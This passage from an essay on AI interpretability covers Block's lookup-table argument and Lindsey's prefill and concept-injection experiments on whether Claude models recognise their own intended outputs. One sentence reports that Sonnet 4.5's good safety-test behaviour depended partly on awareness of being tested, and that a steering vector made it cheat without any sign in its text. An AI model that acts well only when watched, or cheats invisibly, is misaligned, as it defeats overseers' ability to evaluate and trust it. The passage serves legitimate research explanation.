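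But behaviour can't settle every psychological question, even in principle. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length and answers by looking up the right one. Its conversation would be as good as an intelligent person's, yet few people who saw how it worked would call it intelligent. No real machine could store so many replies, so the example shows only that internals can be relevant. Language models provide more practical cases. Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour on safety tests looked different once researchers had suppressed its awareness of being tested, and the text it wrote while cheating showed no trace of the vector that had made cheating more likely.

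Holtzman and Tan call the two approaches complementary, and the choice between them is usually practical. If two hypotheses about a model predict different replies to some prompt, the easiest test is to try the prompt. Internal access becomes necessary when the hypotheses predict the same replies to every prompt anyone can think of.

### An accident or an intention

One of Lindsey's experiments concerns such a pair of hypotheses. Developers can write the beginning of a model's reply for it, a practice called prefilling. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread". Lindsey then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The model usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

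The model could have worked this out in two ways. It might have reread the conversation and judged that "bread" was an unlikely thing for it to say. Or it might have consulted its own earlier activations, which contained no plan to say "bread". Both hypotheses predict that it will deny that it meant to say the word, so its ordinary replies don't show which is correct.

Lindsey therefore injected the vector for "bread" while the model was reading the original sentence, before the prefilled answer. The text stayed the same, so if the model relied only on the text, it should still have called the word an accident. Instead, it accepted the word as its own more often, and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting an unrelated word did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the prefilled answer. The effect appeared across 50 pairs of sentences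 and words, and was strongest slightly past the middle of the network. Several other Claude models showed it to a lesser degree.

This rules out the hypothesis that the model judges only from the text. It is less clear that the model consults an intention. The injected vector may have worked by making bread seem relevant to the sentence, so that "bread" became a reasonable answer. Lindsey allows for a range of possibilities between rereading the raw text and recalling a plan. An experimenter could narrow the range by injecting concepts that are relevant to the sentence but that the model would never choose to say. Calling the remaining state an intention would also require a theory of whether predicting one's own next word is the same as intending to say it.
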